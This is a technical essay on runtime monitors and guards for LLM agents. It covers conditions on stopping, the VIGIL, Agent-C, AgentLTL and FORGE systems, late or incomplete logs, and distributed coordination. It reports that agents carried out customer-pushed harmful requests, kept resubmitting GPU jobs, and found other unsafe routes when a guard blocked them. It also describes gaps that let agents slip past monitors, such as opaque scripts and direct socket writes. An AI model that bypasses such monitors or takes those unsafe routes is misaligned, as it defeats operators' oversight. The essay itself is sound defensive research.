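| 1 open(ledger) | ledger | |
| 2 open(notes) | ledger, notes | |
| 3 close(notes) | ledger | |
| 4 finish proposed | ledger | denied |
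| 5 close(ledger) | none | |
| 6 finish proposed | none | allowed |

The denial at event 4 should name the ledger, so that the agent can determine what to do next. The equivalent change in Agent-C would be to return the failed end check to the model as an error message, as Agent-C already does when it cannot generate a compliant call.

VIGIL's "until" form can express the same condition for a particular file. For example, after the agent opens the ledger, `finish` is forbidden until the agent closes it. The "until" version gives a verdict while the agent can still act, whereas the "response" version gives one after the run. A policy that covers many files must also require the `close` to concern the same file as the `open`, but Li and colleagues define such shared values only for forms with two patterns, and "until" has three.

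A separate `finish` action also makes clear whether a reply without a tool call is the agent's last message or a question to the customer. If every such reply counts as an attempt to stop, the agent cannot ask for information it needs to complete a duty.

The condition can instead apply to a hand-over. If a colleague or another agent will rely on the result, an unfinished duty starts to cause damage at the hand-over, and the agent may keep working long after that. In VIGIL's main example, a driving system's output must pass validation before hand-over.

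### Where a condition on stopping fails

A process that crashes doesn't propose `finish`, so the guard never evaluates the rule. The software around the agent therefore has to write the end-of-run event, and an ordinary violation rule has to report any duties still open. If leaving a duty open could cause damage, that software should also be able to discharge it, for example by closing files or releasing locks.

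**Exhausted budgets.** Suppose the software stops the agent after ten events. After event 6, two files are open, and the agent needs three more events to close both and finish. If it opens a third file at event 7, it needs four more events but has only three left. A guard that waits for `finish` to check for open files would act too late, so it should deny the `open` at event 7. Agent-C could handle this if its formula also stated that the run ends by event 10. Neither method helps if a close fails and the agent has to repeat it.

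**Duties that can no longer be met.** If a supervisor has irrevocably refused permission to close the ledger, the guard will deny every `finish`. The agent then keeps trying until its budget runs out. The remedy is a second way out, such as a waiver from a supervisor:

```
waived(X, T, F) :- finish(F), open(T, X), waiver(S, X), T < S, S < F.
deny(F) :- finish(F), open(T, X), T < F,
           not closed_by(X, T, F), not waived(X, T, F).
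```

This version of `deny` replaces the earlier one. Only a person or a trusted service should be able to record a waiver, since an agent that could waive its own duties would not have to perform them. If nobody is available, the software can end the run with an error status and a list of the open duties. Agent-C's check before each call can prevent some of these situations, but only if the agent's own call would make the duty impossible and the policy states why.

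An agent that never proposes `finish` never breaks the rule, however many files it leaves open. Li and colleagues found a related problem in instructions that NVIDIA published for agents. The instructions set no limit on retries, and an agent kept resubmitting jobs to a GPU cluster after evaluations had failed. NVIDIA acknowledged the cost as a real concern. A condition on stopping would not have helped, and a duty such as "the evaluation succeeds before you finish" would have encouraged more submissions. Long-running agents need deadlines and retry limits, or regular hand-overs at which the guard can check for open duties.

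The response to a denied `finish` also needs to be chosen carefully. One of AgentLTL's settings ends the run after three violations of the same constraint. If that constraint is a condition on stopping, the third denied `finish` would end the run with the duties still open. Another setting blocks a call with a warning but lets it through if the agent's next call is identical. An agent could then stop by proposing `finish` twice in a row, so the condition would only be a reminder.

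### What the experiments measured

#### VIGIL on 152 labelled runs

Li and colleagues assembled 152 recorded runs from two benchmarks of agent skills, which are packages of instructions and tools. The agent broke a written policy in 72 of the runs. VIGIL flagged 69 of these violations (95.8% recall) and raised 8 false alarms (89.6% precision). Claude Opus 4.6, which judged the same complete traces, caught 48 violations with 5 false alarms. AgentSpec, which checks each action when the agent proposes it, caught 34 with 12 false alarms.

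The selection of runs probably helped VIGIL. Li and colleagues kept a violation only if the trace showed both the broken duty and the events responsible, and they dropped ambiguous cases. A monitor that reads traces will do better on such a set than on an organisation's unselected agent runs.

The results also provide little evidence about open duties in particular. Li and colleagues don't break the results down by form. Their four example categories are required properties of an event, authorisations, preconditions, and the state of the delivered files, and none of the published formulas for these requires a later event. One comparison does suggest that the choice of form matters. When they removed the structured step that turns a written policy into a statement, the language model wrote more flat prohibitions, which missed rules about order and about the final state, and recall fell to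 90.3%.

#### Agent-C on customer-service tasks

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, with 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, each in three trials. A second language model played the customer. They compared two models from 2025 with and without the guard. A task counts as a success only if the agent completed it and followed the policy:

| Model and domain | Conformance without guard | Conformance with guard | Success without guard | Success with guard |
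|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 100% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 100% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 100% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 100% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

They also wrote 17 tasks per domain in which the customer tries to get the agent to break the rules. Without the guard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request in 29.4% of the retail cases. With the guard, neither model did so in a single case.

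A guard that checks every call against the policy should achieve perfect conformance, so the success rates are more informative. They rose in all four comparisons, though only slightly for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on airline tasks. The policies the paper works through are conditions on the next call, such as identifying the customer before opening an order or refunding to the original payment method. The results are therefore much better evidence for blocking calls than for checking duties at the end of a run.

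#### AgentLTL with warnings and forced termination

AgentLTL's benchmark consists of twelve kinds of procedure with up to 50 required tool calls. The tools do simple arithmetic, so nothing in the outside world depends on them. Each of seven models completed 360 runs in each of three settings: without enforcement, with warnings that the model could override by repeating the call, and with termination after three violations of the same constraint. The compliance scores were:

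| Model | No enforcement | Block and warn | Forced termination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |

Warnings raised the score for five of the seven models. Forced termination gave the worst score for three models, although the number in the paper's text is four. The average scores over all seven models are 0.764 without enforcement, 0.855 with warnings and 0.747 with forced termination.

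Open duties help to explain the last figure. Many constraints require the agent to make a certain call at some point. Ending the run early for one violation leaves the remaining calls undone, and each counts as another violation. Outside a benchmark, stopping early can have worse results. *AgentLTL* warns that stopping a transaction halfway can leave a system in an inconsistent state.

The experiment may not show how well the bad-prefix rule itself works. Most interventions concerned either the argument constraints (about 61,000) or the constraints on the overall order of calls (about 63,000). By the paper's definitions, the argument constraints require a call with the right arguments somewhere in the run, and the order constraints require the listed calls in sequence, with other calls allowed in between. An agent can always satisfy both later, so neither has a bad prefix. The live check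 was apparently stricter than these definitions and may have blocked some calls that they allow.

#### Temporal policies on recorded attacks

Kekatos and colleagues replayed recorded agent runs through MonPoly, using the five approval policies described earlier. The AgentDojo recordings for GPT-4o contain 6,680 runs with an attack and 123 without. Across the 22 models with recordings, the policies flagged between 48.4% and 91.7% of successful attacks, depending on the model.

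The policies flagged 23.6% of the unsafe records and 16.3% of the safe ones in R-Judge, a set of 571 agent records that people had labelled safe or unsafe. Most of the unsafe records are harmful because of what a text contains, such as private data or bad advice, and rules about the order of actions can't detect that.

All five policies concern only earlier events, so no duty is open at the end of a run and no later event can cancel a violation. The study therefore avoids this section's main difficulty, but for the same reason a replay can establish exactly when each verdict would have appeared.

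### What a score on finished runs hides

For the 1,931 successful attacks on GPT-4o, the first violation appeared at these points:

| First violation | Attacks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| before the last harmful call | 1,012 | 52.4% |
| at the last harmful call | 342 | 17.7% |
| never | 577 | 29.9% |

The value of the middle group depends on how the operator uses the monitor. A guard checks a call before it runs, so it can still block the last harmful call. If the monitor only alerts a person, the alert arrives after the harm has occurred. In STAC, 61.5% of the attacks fall into this group and 11.8% into the first, because the benchmark builds each attack from harmless steps followed by one harmful step.

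VIGIL's recall of 95.8% has no such breakdown. A violation that VIGIL could have blocked at the second call counts the same as a duty it found undone after the run. For obligations, the useful figure would be how often the agent still had time to act when the operator learned of the open duty.

Scores on finished runs also leave out withdrawn verdicts. Suppose an agent opens ten files in each of 100 runs and closes them all. One monitor reports a violation each time the agent opens a file and withdraws the report when the agent closes it. Another reports only files still open at the end. Both have a false-alarm rate of zero on the finished traces, but the first would have sent 1,000 false alerts in live use. Evaluating the rules after every event, as in the earlier test for rewritten rules, would reveal the difference without rerunning the agent.

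A replay cannot show how an agent reacts to being blocked. Kekatos and colleagues leave this question to future work. The evidence from live agents is mixed. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, describes one on τ-bench in which a guard blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues caution that this finding rests on a single study. Agent-C's success rates on the same benchmark rose, possibly because it applies the full policy to every call and makes the model retry until a call complies.

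The closest evidence on conditions for stopping comes from AgentLTL's warnings, which pushed models past points where they would otherwise have stopped early. This suggests that an agent will often continue with its duties when it cannot stop, at least if the missing step is a tool call it can make itself.

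## What if the log is late or incomplete?

Rule B reports refunds that have no earlier approval, and its violations are final as long as the log arrives complete and in order. Real logs often don't, because agents, approval services and payment providers run on different machines, and their messages can get lost or arrive out of order.

Suppose a supervisor approves order b one second before the agent refunds it, but the approval reaches the monitor after the refund. Rule B's result then depends on how the log orders events:

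| Arrival | Event | When it happened | Violation, ordered by arrival | Violation, ordered by time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | approval(a) | 10:00:00 | none | none |
| 2 | refund(a) | 10:00:01 | none | none |
| 3 | refund(b) | 10:00:03 | b | b |
| 4 | approval(b) | 10:00:02 | b | none |

If the log numbers events by arrival, the approval gets position 4 and the violation verdict stays, even though the agent had permission. If the log orders events by when they happened, the approval goes into the middle of the trace and the verdict is withdrawn, so it was not final.

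A late event can also hide a violation. If a supervisor had revoked the approval of order a just before the refund, but the revocation had arrived last, a guard would have allowed the refund.

An approval that the monitor hasn't seen may be delayed, which is the only case that waiting can fix. The approval and the refund may also be *concurrent*, meaning they happened on different machines and no message between the machines establishes which came first. Or the approval may never have entered any log, in which case a monitor that waits for it will wait forever. Right after the refund, the monitor can't distinguish these three cases.

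### How long should a monitor wait?

Stream-processing systems, which compute results over data that keeps arriving, handle delay by adding completeness markers to the data. A *punctuation* promises that no more items of a certain description will follow, such as "no more approvals for order b". A *watermark* makes this promise for a point in time, such as "every event up to 10:00:03 has arrived". If the rules use the times of events instead of their positions, rule B can wait for a watermark:

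```
% watermark(W): every event up to time W has arrived
violation_b3(O) :- refund(T, O), watermark(W), W >= T,
                   not approved_before(O, T).
```

In the run above, this rule reports nothing at the third arrival. The approval then arrives, and a watermark for 10:00:03 confirms that order b is clean.

A watermark's reliability depends on where it comes from. If an approval service sends its messages in order over one connection, each message shows that all earlier ones have arrived, so the watermark is exact. With several sources, the monitor has to use the lowest of their watermarks, and one machine that sends nothing can delay every verdict. Many systems therefore estimate the watermark, for example by assuming that no event is more than ten seconds late.

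The less time the monitor waits before giving a verdict, the more errors it makes. Suppose 1,000 refunds had an earlier approval and ten had none. For 900 of the approved refunds, the approval reaches the monitor before the refund does. Another 80 approvals arrive within a second of the refund, 15 more within ten seconds, four more within a minute, and the last one an hour after the refund.

| Wait after each refund | False violations | Real violations | Share of reports that are real |
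|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100 | 10 | 9% |
| 1 second | 20 | 10 | 33% |
| 10 seconds | 5 | 10 | 67% |
| 1 minute | 1 | 10 | 91% |
| 1 hour | 0 | 10 | 100% |

Waiting ten seconds removes 95 false reports, and waiting another fifty removes only four more. A minute's delay hardly matters for an audit, but a guard would keep the agent waiting that long.

However, only 110 of the 1,010 refunds have to wait, because the guard can decide at once when an approval has already arrived. If supervisors can revoke approvals, the decision also depends on there being no revocation, so the guard has to wait even when it already has the approval.

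Events can still arrive after an estimated watermark. If the monitor loads a late approval as usual, `violation_b3` loses a violation that the monitor has already reported. If the monitor discards the approval, the violation stays even though it is wrong. It seems better to store late events in a separate relation, so that the reported violation is kept and a reviewer can see the evidence against it.

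### How FORGE waits for its own log

A guard doesn't need to estimate anything if it can identify the events it must wait for. FORGE streams each update of its event graph to several Datalog evaluators, each of which keeps its own copy of the graph. Palumbo and colleagues give every update a sequence number. A query about a proposed call includes the sequence number by which FORGE had registered all the events that led to the call (its backward slice). An evaluator answers only after applying every update up to that number.

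Suppose an approval is update 41 and the message that proposes the refund is update 42. An evaluator that has processed only the first 40 updates would find no approval and deny the refund. Because the query includes the number 42, the evaluator waits for both updates and then allows the refund.

This wait is short because the updates only have to travel within FORGE. With 32 agents running airline tasks at once, the monitor took a median of 0.19 milliseconds per decision, including synchronisation and queuing.

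The sequence number covers only events that FORGE has registered. The protocol also assumes that a function wrapped by FORGE registers its events before anything else can use them. As Palumbo and colleagues point out, this assumption can fail if the function starts concurrent tasks whose messages FORGE doesn't observe separately. For example, one task might read an untrusted web page and pass the text to another task, which sends an email. If FORGE registers the page only when the function returns, it finds no untrusted source when it checks the email and may let it through.

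The graph can also contain arrows that don't reflect any real influence. Palumbo and colleagues call these extra arrows conservative because they may cause stronger blocking, while missing arrows hide part of the run from the policy. This is true of taint, but an extra arrow from an approval to an unrelated refund could let that refund through.

FORGE adds one kind of arrow purely by convention, from the latest message a user could see to the user's next message. If a customer answers "yes" to one question just as the agent's next question appears, the graph could show the "yes" as depending on the second question.

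### Why "not" needs coordination between machines

When several machines each hold part of the log, the *CALM theorem* (short for "consistency as logical monotonicity") shows which rules they can evaluate without waiting for one another. Hellerstein and Alvaro explain that machines can run a program consistently and without coordination exactly when the program is monotone in the facts. "Consistently" means that the results don't depend on the order or delay of messages. "Coordination" means the messages that the machines need even when one of them already holds all the data.

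A ban on refunds after a recorded refusal meets this condition. If one machine logs refunds and another logs refusals, they can simply send each other their facts. A machine that holds both a refund and a refusal for order b reports a violation, and no later message can cancel it. Once every machine has all the facts, they all report the same violations.

Rule A, which looks for refunds with no approval at any time, cannot work like this. Suppose machine 1 holds the refund of order b, and any approval would be on machine 2.

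1. If no approval exists, machine 1 should report a violation. Without coordination, it must do so at some point without having heard from machine 2.
2. Now suppose machine 2 does hold an approval, but its message is slow. Up to that same point, machine 1 has received exactly the same information as before, so it reports the violation again, this time wrongly.

To avoid the error, machine 1 has to wait until machine 2 sends a message that machine 2 has no approval. Machine 1 needs this message, which is a completeness marker, even if it already holds every fact in the system.

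Machine 1 also needs a record that machine 2 exists. Ameloot and colleagues proved, in work that Hellerstein and Alvaro summarise, that the monotone programs are also exactly the ones that don't need a list of the machines in the network. A monitor that draws conclusions from the absence of log entries needs such a list to determine which machines' statements to wait for. If agents can start sub-agents during a run, the list changes, so the software should register each sub-agent before it begins work.

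Rule B's comparison of positions doesn't help here because a fact about an earlier position can still arrive from another machine. Of the rewrites described earlier, only the one based on recorded refusals needs no coordination.

### When each order has a responsible machine

The theorem assumes that any machine might hold any fact. *Weak Forms of Monotonicity and Coordination-Freeness* examines what changes when a fixed scheme assigns every possible fact to particular machines. A machine can then check whether the scheme assigns it a given fact, and if an assigned fact is missing, that fact doesn't exist.

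With this knowledge, the machines can answer a query without coordination exactly when its answers survive every added fact that contains at least one new value, meaning a value that doesn't yet occur in the data. A simplified version of rule A passes this test:

```
violation(O) :- refund(O), not approval(O).
```

An approval of order b would cancel the violation for b, but it contains no new value, because b already appears in the refund. An approval of a new order c does contain a new value, and it leaves the violation for b unchanged. The paper proves that if a Datalog program negates only input relations, adding facts that each contain a new value never removes any of its results.

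The full rule A fails because its approvals also contain a position. The fact `approval(5, b)` contains the new value 5 and cancels the violation. The machine with the refund could not have checked for this fact beforehand because its data didn't contain the value 5.

A different storage scheme solves this problem. It assigns each value to one or more machines and stores each fact on every machine assigned to any value in it, so a machine assigned to order b holds every fact about b. A query then needs no coordination exactly when adding facts made up entirely of new values never removes any of its answers. Rules A, B and C all meet this condition, because an event with a new position and a new order cannot cancel a violation for an old order.

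Rule E, which reports a run in which the agent hasn't read the refund policy, still fails, because adding `read(1, refund_policy)` to an empty log introduces only new values and cancels the violation. If every machine also knows all the values that occur anywhere in the input, no query needs coordination. But a full list of values is a kind of completeness marker, and somebody has to supply it.

These results assume that the input is in place before the machines start. In a live run, any approval of order b will go to the machine responsible for b, but one may still be on its way from the supervisor's phone. Even with a responsible machine, the monitor therefore has to wait, but for one source instead of all of them.

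### When an early answer becomes a commitment

*Complete CALM* (Hellerstein, 2026) extends the theorem from sets of facts to any inputs and outputs that have an order. A larger input contains everything in a smaller one and possibly more, and outputs are ordered the same way by their claims. If each input has one correct output, the system's runs are consistent exactly when larger inputs always give larger outputs.

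This condition covers both kinds of monotonicity used so far. It is monotonicity in the facts when the inputs are sets of facts, and monotonicity in the trace when they are prefixes of a run, ordered by extension. Hellerstein also obtains the weaker forms for responsible machines by restricting which larger inputs count as extensions.

The paper's main example is an election with three voters and two candidates. Each candidate has one vote, and the third vote hasn't arrived. If "no winner" means "no winner so far", a later result only adds to it, so an official can announce it immediately. If the announcement is final, the third vote could contradict it, so the official has to close the polls and refuse that vote. Hellerstein calls an irrevocable decision like this a *commitment*. Locks, consensus protocols and other forms of coordination enforce commitments.

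A monitor can report "no approval so far" without coordination. To report a final "no approval", it has to commit to ignoring any approval that arrives later. With an estimated watermark, the monitor makes this commitment when a timer runs out. Hellerstein gives a similar example, in which the coordinator of a database transaction stops waiting before the last machine has voted.

A machine can make a commitment alone if no other machine can decide the same question. For example, if one guard decides on all refunds of order b, it can deny a refund without coordinating with other machines. If two guards both decide on refunds of b, they have to agree first.

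The extended theorem also covers tasks with several correct outputs, such as choosing a leader. For these tasks, any outputs permitted for the same input must have a common extension among the outputs permitted later. Two different leaders have no common extension, so choosing one requires a commitment.

Systems often make their commitments in one place. For example, if several copies of a database read their commands from a shared log, the log fixes one order for them and the copies need no further coordination. A monitor with rule B can also use a shared log, but the log then imposes an order on concurrent events that had none.

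### When the log invents an order

Suppose the agent refunds order b on one machine while a supervisor approves it on another, and the machines don't exchange messages until later. Rule B reports a violation if the log puts the refund first, but not if it puts the approval first. Both logs describe the same run, so the verdict depends on details such as network speed. Timestamps may not help, because the clocks of two machines can differ by more than the time between the events.

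Palumbo and colleagues instead model a run as a *partial order*, in which some pairs of events have no order at all. One event comes before another only if the same participant produced them in that order, or if a chain of messages and tool results leads from one to the other. In Datalog, each event then needs a name instead of a position:

```
before(X, Y) :- edge(X, Y).
before(X, Y) :- edge(X, Z), before(Z, Y).
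informed(R) :- refund(R, O), approval(P, O), before(P, R).
violation_p(R) :- refund(R, O), not informed(R).
```

If the approval did not reach the agent before the refund, no path of edges connects the two, and the rule reports a violation regardless of which event comes first in the log. This policy is more specific than rule B because an approval counts only if the agent could have known about it. An operator who wants to accept other approvals has to decide how to order them.

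Leucker uses temporal logic to achieve the same independence from the logging order. Whoever writes the policy declares which kinds of action are independent of each other. A three-valued monitor for this logic then gives the same verdict on any two logs that can be turned into each other by swapping neighbouring independent actions. But the monitor's size can grow faster than any fixed tower of exponentials as the policy nests more "until" operators.

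The logic also restricts what a policy can require. If approvals and refunds are independent, no formula can express "approval before refund", because swapping the two must not change the verdict. If the author declares them dependent, the log's order matters again. FORGE's graph seems better suited to approvals because it orders individual events, and one approval may reach the agent before the refund while another doesn't.

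Leucker contrasts this approach with the predictive monitors mentioned earlier, which also check other possible orders of the observed events. For the concurrent refund, such a monitor would warn about both logs. This is useful to an operator who wants to know whether a run complied only by luck.

### When nobody recorded the event

Many of VIGIL's verdicts depend on something being absent from the log, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that this requires a complete record. They therefore assume that a trusted collector logs every tool call. VIGIL can't detect anything that doesn't appear as a tool call, such as a computation inside an opaque script.

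If this assumption fails, VIGIL can miss violations or report false ones. In one of the paper's examples, a run satisfies a ban on network access because the trace contains no network call. If the agent starts a script that opens a connection, the trace may contain only the start of the script, and VIGIL would miss the violation. If a script checks a file internally, VIGIL might report that the agent skipped a required check. VIGIL's traces also keep only a limited part of each tool's output, so they could omit a "passed" message beyond the limit.

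FORGE relies on a similar assumption, which Palumbo and colleagues call faithful observation. Agent code that writes directly to a network socket bypasses FORGE, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

An open-world monitor drops this assumption and leaves unobserved facts unknown. In *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information*, Ferrando and Malvone (2024) test the idea on a simulated rover that inspects barrels of nuclear waste. The monitor cannot always distinguish a cut in a barrel from a rust stain. A standard monitor would treat a missing "cut" as "no cut". Theirs replaces each fact with two, "known to be true" and "known to be false". If a barrel has neither a cut nor a stain, the monitor records "cut" as known to be false. If it has just one of the two, the monitor records "cut" as neither known to be true nor known to be false.

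Ferrando and Malvone's monitor can return "undefined" as well as the usual "true", "false" and "?". "Undefined" means that no continuation of the run can give the monitor a definite answer, so waiting won't help, as it might with "?". Two further verdicts cover runs where the monitor could still return "true" but not "false", or the reverse. Missing information can keep the monitor from reaching a definite answer, but Ferrando and Malvone prove that whenever it returns "true" or "false", a monitor with full information would return the same.

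A Datalog author can get part of this benefit with a separate relation for known absences:

```
violation_k(O) :- refund(T, O), no_approval_before(O, T).
unknown(O) :- refund(T, O), not approved_before(O, T),
              not no_approval_before(O, T).
```

The approval service supplies `no_approval_before(b, 3)` after searching its own complete records. The `unknown` relation is provisional because an answer from the service can still remove an order from it.

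Suppose an agent pays 1,000 refunds and the log contains approvals for 950 of them. Of the other 50, 20 had no approval and 30 had approvals that the log lost during an outage. The service can confirm that 12 of the 20 had no approval. The outage also affected the other eight, so those eight and the 30 with lost approvals remain unknown, 38 in total.

| How the guard treats a missing approval | Blocked | Needlessly blocked | Missed violations |
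|---|---|---|---|
| closed world: missing means absent | 50 | 30 | 0 |
| open world: block known absences only | 12 | 0 | 8 |
| open world: also block unknown cases | 50 | 30 | 0 |
| open world: ask a person about unknown cases | 20 | 0 | 0 |

The last row assumes the reviewer decides all 38 unknown cases correctly. Blocking every unknown case gives the same result as the closed world, so the open world helps only if someone can resolve those cases or if missing a few violations is acceptable.

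For prohibitions, the drawbacks are reversed. Under a ban on network access, a closed-world monitor misses every connection that isn't in the log. When the agent runs an opaque script, an open-world monitor cannot rule out a connection, so a guard that blocks unknown cases would block all such scripts, though most are probably harmless.

An operator can make this choice separately for each relation. The closed-world assumption is reasonable for refunds if only one tool can pay them and that tool logs every payment. It is much harder to justify for network access if the agent can run arbitrary code.

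Sequence numbers can reveal some gaps in the log. If the approval service numbers its messages and the log contains 17 and 19, the monitor can detect that 18 is missing and treat refunds with no logged approval as unknown until it arrives. Sequence numbers can't reveal a missing approval that a supervisor gave by phone, because the service never numbered it.
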